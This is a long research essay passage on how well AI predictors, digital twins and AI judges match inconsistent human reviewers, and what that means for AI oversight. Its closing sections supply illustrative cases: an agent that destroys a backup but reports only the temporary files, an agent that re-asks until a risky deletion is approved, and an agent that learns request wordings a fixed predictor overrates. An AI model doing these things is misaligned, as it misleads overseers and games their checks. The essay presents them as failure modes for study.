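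Bridgers replied for the authors that people can certainly be wrong about their own values in practice, for example under time pressure. She had meant that an action can't be in line with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions. She conceded that "accuracy" was misleading and that it would have been better to call people the source of information about human values. To get better information from people, she suggested deliberation, expert judgment and AI help in countering their biases.

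Steiner accepted that people are the source but thought that making them more accurate was the wrong plan. He argued that people's conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone framed the arguments, and that some people may regard their snap judgments as an important part of who they are. He proposed that the AI instead learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. He added that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so an AI that could accurately predict its decisions wouldn't need it to meet. In a final reply, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues asked how anyone would know, without asking people, that the AI's notion of values was robust or its predictions accurate.

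Christiano's counterfactual loop partly answers that question by consulting the real committee on a random sample of decisions. This can show that the predictor matches the committee, but not which decision it should match if the committee would have decided differently after reading other material. Bridgers's minimum condition doesn't settle this either. Some people would endorse removing the comment about the parking space and others would endorse leaving it up, so both actions meet the condition. Steiner's alternative is no easier to apply, because he doesn't specify what a robust notion of values would imply when people are split 60 to 40.

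People who build tests now face this problem in practice. *Sampura Research human AI complementarity for alignment* announces a nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million, founded by researchers who left Google DeepMind, where they had worked on this agenda. They plan to build better "judges" (people, AI systems or combinations of the two that assess an AI's behaviour) and rank them on a leaderboard. A commenter asks how they will score verdicts on which reasonable people could disagree, such as whether a reply shows cultural bias or encourages dependence on an AI companion. The leaderboard will need to define which verdict counts as correct in each of those cases, and a judge that ranks first at predicting the majority's verdict could rank much lower at predicting one reached after careful thought.

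## How close AI predictors come to people's own consistency

Whichever answer developers choose as the target, they need a way to tell how well a model predicts it. Matching 70% of a person's answers is a poor result if the person always repeats those answers, and a good one if the person repeats only 60% of them. Normalized accuracy allows for this by dividing the model's accuracy by the person's retest agreement:

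normalized accuracy = accuracy / retest agreement

A score of 1 means the model matches the person's answers as often as the person repeats them. Scores can exceed 1. In the folder deletion example, the best possible accuracy is 70% and retest agreement is 58%, so the best predictor scores 1.21.

### Simulating a thousand people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to test AI simulations of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life, work, health and politics. They then completed surveys and experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. To simulate each person, the researchers gave a language model the full interview transcript and told it to answer as that person would.

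On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched 69% of participants' answers, while participants gave the same answer 81% of the time when asked again. Normalized accuracy, which divides a simulation's accuracy by the participant's own consistency, averaged 0.85. Simulations given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71.

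In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and dropped 27 questions that the interview had asked in almost the same words. They also moved normalized accuracy to the supplement and put raw accuracy beside raw retest agreement, which is easier to interpret:

| Source of the prediction | Share of the person's answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
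| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from both | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation has a normalized accuracy of about 0.92, but predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 0.75 without any knowledge of the individual. A more informative measure is how far the simulation gets from that baseline towards the accuracy ceiling. With retest agreement of 79.5%, the ceiling is between 79.5% and 89%, however many options the questions have, so the best simulation covers between 45% and 67% of the distance.

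The conditions favoured the simulations. The survey-based versions were given the person's answers to all the other survey questions, including ones closely related to the question being predicted. For example, when predicting whether someone thought sex before marriage was wrong, the model had that person's answer to the same question about 14- to 16-year-olds. In the interviews, participants also directly answered about 10% of the questions and gave reasonable grounds for inferring their answers to another 31%.

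Participants also played five games in which they divided or risked real money. Their interviews provided a basis for inferring these choices in fewer than 6% of cases, and the simulations did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulation was off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for the average choice. Participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

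Park and colleagues originally normalized correlations as they did accuracy, dividing by the retest correlation. The revision uses Spearman's correction instead, which divides by the square root of that correlation. For personality traits, the best simulation's correlation was 0.86 and the retest correlation was 0.95, so the change lowers the adjusted figure from 0.91 to 0.88.

### Why 87.7% overstates the closeness

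Companies and researchers now call simulations of particular people "digital twins". *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for building them. Over about a month, 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and preferences in three waves. A fourth wave repeated 88 of them, which came from classic experiments on biased judgment and a study of what people would buy at various prices. The twins had to predict each person's first answers to those 88 questions from that person's answers to the rest.

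Toubia and colleagues report that the baseline twins were 71.7% accurate, which is 87.7% of the participants' retest agreement of 81.7%. Random guessing was 59.2% accurate, or 72% of the same benchmark.

If every question had been yes/no, retest agreement of 81.7% would allow an accuracy of up to 90%. The comparison then looks quite different:

| Measure | Twins | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 72% | 59% |
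| Share of retest agreement | 88% | 72% |
| Share of a 90% ceiling | 80% | 66% |
| Share of the distance from guessing to retest agreement | 56% | 0% |
| Share of the distance from guessing to a 90% ceiling | 41% | 0% |

This conversion is only illustrative, because many of the questions used scales. For those, accuracy is 1 minus the distance between two answers divided by the scale's range. Answers of 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale are one step apart out of a possible six, so they count as 83% accurate.

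A similar limit still applies, because the gap between a person's two answers can't be larger than the sum of the two answers' distances from the prediction. If both answers vary around the same settled view, the prediction's average error must be at least half the average gap. The gap here was 18.3 points, so no predictor could have an average error below 9.1 points, and the ceiling on accuracy is at most 90.9%. The ceiling is at least 81.7%, because a predictor could score that by copying the person's earlier answer. The twins were between 10 and 19 points short of the ceiling.

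### Telling people apart

A predictor can be accurate without distinguishing between individuals. Suppose half of a group answers 4 on a seven-point scale and the other half answers 5. A model that predicts 4 for everyone is 92% accurate by the same measure.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested for this by inviting the Twin-2K participants back for 19 new studies. These measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. For each outcome, the researchers checked whether the people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers:

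| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 past answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| None (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Giving the AI more than 500 of a person's answers improved its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points over giving it nothing about the person, and by no significant amount over giving it 14 demographic facts. The answers did improve the correlation, but only to 0.20. Noise in people's answers is a poor explanation for this low correlation. By Spearman's limit, 0.20 would be the highest possible correlation only if the answers had a reliability of about 0.04, which would make them almost pure noise.

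Newer models have much the same problem. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the original Twin-2K test with six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, compared with 71.7% in the original test. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than those from random answers.

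Correlations across the questions that one person answered were much higher. High correlations of this kind are easier to achieve, because a model that knows which statements most people agree with can reproduce that pattern for anyone. Peng and colleagues point out that the much higher correlations in the interview study were of this kind.

The models' errors in predicting people's answers also had a consistent direction, toward answers that may be more sensible than the ones people gave. One task was to guess a series of outcomes when one outcome was more likely than the other. All the models used the best strategy, which is to choose the likelier outcome every time, but only about 30% of people did. In another task, about 45% of people refused a vaccine that was less dangerous than the disease, while five of the models produced refusal rates below 10%.

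Better information about a person can make predictions of their answers more accurate. In the 2026 revision by Park and colleagues, simulations based on demographics matched the person 61% of the time and matched a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, the figures were 73% and 64%, so the simulation was closer to the person than to the generic answer. Zhang and Ma found that for personality questions, a subset of closely related answers predicted nearly as well as all the information they had. To predict a particular reviewer of AI actions, developers would probably do better to collect that reviewer's decisions on similar requests than a long general profile.

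### Replacing some of the people

Predictors can reduce how many people researchers have to ask. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested whether digital twins are good enough for this. They used prediction-powered inference, which averages a model's predictions over many people, then corrects that average using the model's typical error on a smaller group who actually answered.

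The correction removes the model's bias but is uncertain because it comes from a small group. The final estimate is more precise than the small group's average only if the model can predict who will answer unusually high or low. In an experiment with two conditions, the model must predict who differs from others in the same condition. If the correlation between people's answers and the predictions is ρ after removing each condition's average, the predictions reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction of ρ².

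If a study recruits only 90% of the people it planned for, the twins would have to reduce the variance by 10% to make up the shortfall, which requires a correlation of about 0.32. In 12 experiments rebuilt from the Twin-2K data, the median correlation was 0.03 and the highest was 0.26. When Wang and colleagues drew 500 samples for each experiment, the twins never made up the shortfall.

This was true even where the twins got the average effect nearly right. In an experiment on framing, the wording changed people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, but the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers within each condition was 0.003. An AI that predicts a reviewer could similarly match the reviewer's overall approval rate while failing to predict which requests the reviewer would approve.

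Wang and colleagues also tested predictions of how far Democrats and Republicans exaggerate each other's hostility, where personal information should help more. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, had an average correlation of 0.22. Even with a correction tuned on the full sample, no model reduced the variance by more than 6.9%. These results cover only the models and prompts the researchers tried, and a model trained on people's past answers might do better.

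### Scoring against stable answers

Developers need a retest to calculate normalized accuracy, but in 2021 Mitchell Gordon, Michael Bernstein and colleagues introduced another way to allow for noise, called disagreement deconvolution. It estimates each annotator's consistency, infers the answer each would usually give, and compares the classifier's output with all of those answers instead of with a majority vote.

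Suppose that 70% of annotators consider a comment toxic, 30% do not, and each gives a label that contradicts their own settled view one time in ten. A classifier that calls the comment toxic agrees with the majority vote, but it matches only 66% of the individual labels and 70% of the settled views. Of the 34 points between a perfect score and 66%, disagreement between annotators accounts for 30 and their inconsistency for four.

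When Gordon and colleagues rescored a classifier of toxic comments, its ROC AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The score fell because the original scoring used majority votes, which leave out the answers of everyone who disagreed. The result is several years old, but this reason still applies.

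A lower score doesn't necessarily mean the classifier could be improved. If it gives each comment one score for everybody, it can't agree with people on both sides when they have opposite settled views, and 0.73 might be close to the best such a classifier could do. The method also depends on an estimate of how often people contradict themselves. If that estimate is too low, the method will count passing slips as lasting opinions.

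### AI judges and agreement between people

Developers usually compare how often an AI judge agrees with people to how often two people agree with each other. OpenAI did this in 2025 for GDPval, a test of how well AI models do professional work. Experts compared pieces of work in pairs, and an automated grader tried to predict their preferences. The grader agreed with the experts about 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time. The figures were almost identical for the 2026 model that compared research reports.

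The five-point gap may understate how much GDPval's grader could improve. If every comparison were a choice between two options, guessing would score 50%, and 71% agreement between experts would allow a judge to score up to 82%. The grader would then have covered between half and three quarters of the distance from guessing to the ceiling, depending on where the ceiling lies between 71% and 82%. These figures are rough because GDPval's experts could also declare a tie. HealthBench's grader may also have room to improve.

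Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed the alternative annotator test in 2025 as a formal procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. It requires at least three people who have labelled the same items. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees more closely with the others. A tie counts in favour of both.

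The model beats the person if its share of these comparisons is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin is included because a model is cheaper, and the suggested value is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With a margin of 0.2 and enough items, a model with a share of 75% could beat a person with a share of 90%. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

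This is more careful than comparing two averages, because it tests the model against each person and accounts for sampling error. But a model can pass by giving typical answers, even if they are wrong. Suppose three reviewers each call every request in a batch "harmful" 80% of the time, and a model always calls them harmful. The model does at least as well as the person left out on 99% of requests, and the person does at least as well as the model on 87%, so the model would pass easily even if every request were harmless.

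A model can pass without reaching the best possible score. For example, a model that matched these reviewers on 70% of requests would beat their 68% agreement with each other but still be ten points below the best possible score.

### Errors on the same cases

An AI judge can also match people's accuracy while making different mistakes. Suppose a human reviewer and an AI judge each decide 90 of an AI agent's 100 requests correctly. The reviewer's ten mistakes might concern harmless emails, while the judge's might include every request to delete a backup. Replacing the reviewer with the judge would leave accuracy unchanged but remove the safeguard against deleting backups.

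Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020, is kappa applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. If the reviewer and the judge made their mistakes independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82 of the 100 requests. If they fail on the same ten requests, they agree in this way on all 100, and error consistency is 1. If they fail on different requests, they agree on 80, and error consistency is −0.11.

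Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard image-recognition networks. The networks made very similar errors to each other, but on two of the three sets of altered images, their errors matched people's barely more than expected by chance. Networks that were better at recognising ordinary photographs did not make more human-like errors.

Some newer models make errors that are as consistent with people's as people's are with each other. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) gave 45 models 80 black silhouettes of objects and compared their answers with those of ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the level of agreement between people's errors. The best of the four was Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 typically reached 78% of that level. Accuracy was a weak guide to how human-like a model's errors were.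 In 37% of pairs of models, the more accurate one made less human-like errors.

A model can exceed the consistency between people, which Athreya and Malladi call a ceiling, for the same reason that a predictor can exceed retest agreement. Suppose 90% of people recognise each picture in one half of a test, and 30% recognise each picture in the other half. If people's errors are otherwise independent, error consistency between two people is 0.38. A model that gets all of the first half right and all of the second half wrong always does what most people do, so its error consistency with them is 0.60.

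These experiments tested only how people and models recognize objects in pictures, where the right answer is known. To run the same check on an AI judge, developers would need requests whose consequences they already know, and would need the judge and several people to assess each one independently. Questions of taste or value may have no right answer, so for those, developers could check only whether the judge disagrees with the majority on the same cases as individual people do.

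## When a model of inconsistent judges is more accurate than the judges

How closely a predictor matches people doesn't determine how often it is right. In the folder deletion example, the best predictor always forecasts approval, which the overseer gives on seven days out of ten. If the files are worthless, approval is correct, so the predictor is always right and the overseer is right 70% of the time. If the files matter, the predictor is always wrong and the overseer is right 30% of the time.

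### Replacing a judge with a formula

Psychologists have studied the favourable case for decades under the name judgmental bootstrapping. They fit a simple formula to a judge's past judgments, then use the formula in the judge's place. (This is unrelated to the statistical resampling technique called bootstrapping.) *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes the fitting step as a regression of the expert's forecasts on the information the expert used. The regression doesn't need the right answers, so the method is useful where they arrive late or never, as is often the case when training reward models.

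In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) explains why a model of a judge might be more accurate than the judge. His example is a psychologist who estimates how likely callers to a suicide prevention centre are to kill themselves. The psychologist "has his days", when boredom, fatigue and distraction change his answers to identical cases. Suppose his estimates have a correlation of 0.40 with the outcomes. Goldberg asks whether anyone could raise that to 0.50 without collecting data on outcomes. By Spearman's formula, removing the inconsistency would do so if the estimates had a reliability of 0.64, because 0.40/√0.64 is 0.50.

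Goldberg tested the idea on data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg made a formula by finding the weights for the 11 scores that best reproduced that clinician's ratings. He used the diagnoses only to test the formulas.

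The typical clinician's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical formula's at 0.31. The formula was more accurate than the clinician it modeled in 25 of the 29 cases. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the clinicians in 72% of comparisons. The gain was small, and at one of the seven sites the typical formula did worse than the typical clinician, at 0.13 against 0.20. But the formulas did better overall on a task that should have suited the clinicians, since many of them believed that the meaning of one score depends on the others, which a weighted sum can't represent.

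### The lens model equation

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, shows where the gain comes from. The judge can't see the truth directly and has to infer it from cues, such as the 11 scores. Researchers fit two linear formulas to the same cues, one that predicts the truth and one that predicts the judge's ratings. The judge's accuracy is then

r = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

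| Term | Meaning | Typical clinician |
|---|---|---|
| r | Correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth | 0.28 |
| R_e | Correlation between the truth and the formula fitted to it | 0.46 |
| R_s | Correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula fitted to them | 0.77 |
| G | Correlation between the two formulas' predictions | 0.68 |
| C | Correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained | 0.08 |

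The equation follows from splitting both the truth and the ratings into a fitted part and a leftover part. Regression leaves each leftover uncorrelated with every cue, and so with both fitted parts. The ratings and the truth can therefore be correlated only through their fitted parts or through their leftovers. If we scale the truth and the ratings to have a standard deviation of 1, the fitted parts have standard deviations of R_e and R_s, and the leftovers have standard deviations equal to the two square roots. Multiplying each pair of standard deviations by the matching correlation, G for the fitted parts and C for the leftovers, gives the two terms.

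Using the formula in place of the judge discards the judge's leftover. What remains correlates with the truth at G × R_e, which for the typical clinician is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. R_s has dropped out. The formula is therefore more accurate than the judge when

G × R_e × (1 − R_s) > C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses by departing from their own formula, and the right side is the accuracy they gain if some of those departures are justified. For the typical clinician, the loss is about 0.07 and the gain is a little under 0.05.

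R_s measures how well a weighted sum fits a judge's answers. It is often called consistency, but the two differ slightly. A judge who always applied the same complicated rule would give identical answers every time and still have an R_s below 1, because a weighted sum can't reproduce the rule. If the rule were good, C would be high and the formula could do worse than the judge.

### Results across many tasks

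Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) combined lens model results for 259 tasks (249 in the version published in 2008) from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. People's judgments correlated with the truth at 0.55 on average, and formulas fitted to those judgments correlated with it at an estimated 0.64. The estimate is probably too high, because it comes from the same judgments that researchers used to fit the formulas and not from new cases. Camerer's *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) concluded more modestly that the method improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions.

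*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error, among other problems. That is good reason to distrust their exact averages. It affects the comparison between judge and formula less, because noise in the recorded outcomes lowers the judge's and the formula's correlations with those outcomes by the same proportion.

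Karelaia and Hogarth found that formulas had a larger advantage when outcomes were predictable and judges were not. The advantage was smaller when judges had more expertise or had to work out the cues for themselves. C averaged 0.17 in studies of experts and 0.03 in studies of novices, so the experts apparently knew something that the formulas left out.

Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), knew of one published exception. Robert Libby had asked 43 loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers correctly predicted the outcome for 74% of the firms, and their formulas did so for 72%. But several of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them before fitting, 72% of the formulas were more accurate than their officers. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, correctly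 predicted the outcome for 80% of the firms, more than either the officers or their formulas.

### Random weights

It is tempting to conclude that the formula captures the judge's expertise and leaves out the noise. Dawes pointed out that this needs a further test. Any fixed formula is perfectly consistent, so the judge's weights should also be better than weights that came from nowhere in particular. He and Bernard Corrigan made 10,000 formulas for each of five tasks, choosing the weights at random but making sure that each cue counted in the right direction. The table gives average correlations with the truth:

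| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of a shape under an invented rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

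The random weights did about as well as the judges' weights, and equal weights did better on every task. Weighted sums of the same cues tend to resemble each other. If two cues are unrelated, a formula that counts the first double still correlates at 0.80 with one that counts the second double. The correlation is higher if the cues tend to rise together.

In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) ran a larger version of this test on real hiring decisions. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs, in one sample from a financial company and two from a food retailer. They rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, then combined these into an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel kept the seven ratings but combined them using random positive weights, the same for every candidate, and compared the totals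 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. They repeated this 10,000 times. In a second simulation, they drew new weights for each candidate.

| Correlation with job performance | Financial company | Retailer, first sample | Retailer, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Same random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
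| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

A formula that used the same weights for every candidate was more accurate than the experts in 77% of the runs at the financial company and in every run at the retailer. Changing the weights from one candidate to the next cut the formula's accuracy by about half, which at the retailer left it roughly as accurate as the experts.

These results badly weaken the claim that a bootstrapped formula succeeds because it captures how experts weigh evidence. As Dawes put it, a judge whose formula does no better than random weights isn't "following valid principles but following them poorly". The experts still contributed a good deal, since in the hiring study they supplied all seven ratings that the random formulas added up. Dawes thought people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He cites a study in which doctors coded features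 of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long patients lived, but a formula based on the doctors' codes did.

Experts' weights may still matter, for two reasons. First, Goldberg's 29 formulas were all perfectly consistent, yet their accuracy ranged from 0.16 to 0.43, so some clinicians had much better weights than others. Nobody could have told which clinicians those were without the diagnoses. Second, the hiring study pooled between 23 and 30 assessors in each sample, because most had seen too few candidates to analyse separately. If each assessor applied a fixed policy that differed from the others', they would look inconsistent when pooled, so part of the experts' disadvantage could be stable pattern noise.

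A reward model that is more accurate than its labellers might likewise be so only because it is more consistent. Developers could check this by comparing its accuracy with that of a checklist that gives equal weight to each consideration the labellers named.

### Averaging several judges

Averaging also removes noise, and in Goldberg's data it worked better than modelling. The average rating of all 29 clinicians correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula. Fitting a formula to that average lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency and the formula left out some valid judgment that a weighted sum couldn't capture. But averaging takes more work, because all 29 clinicians have to rate every patient, whereas a formula needs them only while someone is building it.

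For yes/no questions, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. If each answer is right with the same probability, independently of the others, the majority is right this often:

| One answer | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Voting makes people more accurate where they are usually right but less accurate where they are usually wrong, as radiologists were on the "wicked" mammograms. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time on 90 of an AI agent's requests and 40% of the time on the other ten. One reviewer gets about 76 of the 100 right, and a majority of five gets about 88. But on the ten difficult requests, the single reviewer gets four right and the majority only three. Averaging ratings also can't remove errors that mostly point in one direction, as in the PluriHarms harm ratings.

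### Random mistakes in the labels

A predictor can average out mistakes without asking anyone the same question twice, because it pools the labels of similar cases. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, analysed how well this can work. They imagine a new customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by studying travellers whose bags other staff have searched thoroughly. Occasionally a search misses a smuggler's stash, or finds contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's bag. They assume that each label is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the rest, and that η is below ½.

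Suppose the official considers a rule that misclassifies a share d of travellers. By the same arithmetic as for test scores measured against faulty labels, the share of labels it disagrees with is

disagreement = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule, with d = 0, disagrees with a share η of the labels, and every worse rule disagrees with more. If the correct rule is among the candidates, the official can pick the candidate that disagrees with the fewest labels. With enough examples, that rule will be as close to correct as the official wants.

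Noise slows learning because it narrows the gap between how often a correct rule and a bad one match the labels. If a fraction η of the labels are wrong, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2η. Detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many examples, so the data needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)². That is 2.8 times as much when 20% of labels are wrong, 25 times at 40%, and 2,500 times at 49%, but even then the mistakes set no lower limit on the predictor's error.

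Real overseers err more often on some kinds of cases than on others, but the argument still works as long as their error rate stays below one half for every kind.

### Mistakes that fall in the same place

The situation is different if someone chooses where the mistakes go. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) assumes that each example has a probability β of coming from an adversary who knows the correct rule and can supply any example with any label.

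Say β is 10%, so that about 900 of 1,000 labelled requests are genuine. A hundred of the genuine ones ask to delete backups, and their correct label is "block". The adversary spends its 100 examples on similar requests with the label "approve". A learner now sees 100 labels of each kind, and would see exactly the same thing if "approve" were correct and the adversary had supplied the "block" labels. Collecting more data only produces more of the same even split. If the learner settles on the wrong answer, it will fail on 100 of every 900 genuine requests, or 11%. In general the floor is

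β / (1 − β)

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that predictors can halve this minimum error rate if they are allowed to answer at random. In the example, a predictor that decides about backups by coin toss is wrong on 5.6% of genuine requests instead of 11%. When used for oversight, it could instead report the 50% probability and let a person decide.

An adversary who can only change labels, but can choose which ones, can do more damage. A predictor that gives fixed answers may then have an error rate up to twice the share of labels changed. Blanc notes that the result depends on how error is measured. If the adversary changes 10% of the labels, a predictor that fits them as well as possible will match about 90% of them but may be right in only 80% of cases.

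Human reviewers aren't usually trying to sabotage anyone, but their mistakes can cluster in a similar way. In each row of this invented table, reviewers are wrong on 10% of all requests. The predictor has unlimited labels and always gives the reviewers' likelier answer:

| Where the reviewers' mistakes fall | Predictor matches reviewers | Predictor is right |
|---|---|---|
| On all requests, 10% of the time | 90% | 100% |
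| On a quarter of requests, 40% of the time | 90% | 100% |
| On 15% of requests, two thirds of the time | 95% | 85% |
| On 10% of requests, every time | 100% | 90% |

The predictor removes the reviewers' noise but copies any errors that most of them share. In the first two rows, this makes it more accurate than the reviewers, who are right 90% of the time. In the third row, it is less accurate than they are because it repeats the shared error even when a real reviewer would have been right. It agrees with the reviewers more in the last two rows than in the first two, so a developer who looked only at agreement would prefer the less accurate predictors.

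Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a formula fitted to their judgments will also give that information the wrong weight.

### Modelling what reviewers believe

If a shared mistake comes from a false belief about what an AI system did, developers might be able to correct for it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modeling the evaluator's beliefs and interpreting the feedback in light of them.

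Suppose an AI agent deletes temporary files, which a reviewer values at +2, and destroys a backup, which the reviewer would value at −9. The agent reports only the temporary files, and the reviewer gives it +2. An ordinary reward model learns that the whole episode is worth +2. A system that modeled the reviewer's beliefs would apply the rating only to the temporary files. If the reviewer gave −7 on another occasion when both deletions were visible, the system could infer that a lost backup is worth −9 and rescore the first episode at −7.

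That calculation needs at least one rating from a reviewer who knew about a lost backup. If reviewers never find out about a lost backup, any value assigned to losing one fits their ratings equally well. Lang and Forré characterise mathematically when this kind of ambiguity remains. They also propose a looser requirement, "belief model covering", which would make the method rely less on a precise model of the reviewer's beliefs. Their preliminary idea for building such models is to adapt the internal representations of large AI models to mimic what human evaluators believe.

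The proposal depends on distinguishing a false belief from an unusual preference. A reviewer who knew about the backup and didn't mind losing it would also give +2, and a system that assumed the reviewer didn't know would overrule a real preference. Knowing what a reviewer believes about the agent's actions also doesn't help if the reviewer has the facts right but weighs them badly, as some of Goldberg's clinicians apparently did with the test scores.

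Developers could test a belief model by telling some reviewers exactly what the agent did and asking them to rate its behavior again. Some ratings would change just because people are inconsistent, so a second group would have to rate the same episodes twice without learning anything new. Only the difference between the two groups would be evidence that false beliefs had affected the original ratings.

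## What inconsistency does once an oversight system is in use

A predictor that is usually right can still mislead a system that searches for whatever the predictor scores highest. In best-of-N sampling, for example, an AI model writes N answers to one question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. That answer is usually better than average, but its score tends to be too high, because an answer is more likely to be chosen if the scoring errors favour it.

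*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when the scores have no bias. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54, with a hundred 2.51 and with a thousand 3.24. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of √(2 ln N) on this average for N options, so the excess keeps growing, but ever more slowly.

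The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put three options one standard deviation apart. The winner's score was too high by 0.54 on average, and the best option won 73% of the time. With two standard deviations between options, the figures were 0.21 and 92%. The original paper gave overestimates of only 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

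If the options' true values and the scoring errors both follow bell curves, reliability determines how much of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the split, half of which is an old formula from animal breeding:

real lead = reliability × measured lead

overestimate = (1 − reliability) × measured lead

If reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences in quality, then with a reliability of 0.4, the highest-scoring of ten options scores 1.54 standard deviations above average, of which 0.62 is real and 0.92 is error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that this includes all error, not only occasion noise, so a predictor that always gives the same answer the same score is just as exposed to this overestimate.

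Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each score towards the average in proportion to its unreliability. In the example, it would cut the winner's lead from 1.54 to 0.62. If all the scores are equally reliable, the correction doesn't change which option wins, but it can change whether the winner looks good enough to act on.

The problem is worse when a system keeps any change that appears to help. Suppose an AI system proposes a change to itself that would lower its performance by one point, and the test has a standard deviation of one point. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. When it does, the recorded gain will average about half a point.

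### A live overseer and a fixed predictor

Suppose an overseer would approve a risky deletion three times out of ten. An AI agent that may ask again after each refusal will get approval within ten attempts 97% of the time, if the answers are independent. A fixed predictor that always gives the likelier answer will refuse all ten times. A system with a live overseer therefore needs a rule that a refusal stands.

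A fixed predictor has the opposite weakness, because its errors repeat and an agent can learn to exploit them. Suppose the agent can word a request in ten ways, all equally risky, and each wording's score has an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors come from the overseer's passing moods, the wording that scores best today will have an average error of zero tomorrow, so the agent has nothing lasting to learn. If they come from a fixed predictor, the best-scoring wording is overrated by about 1.54 every time, and training will teach the agent to use it. A new human rating of that wording would reveal the error, but rerunning the same predictor would repeat it.

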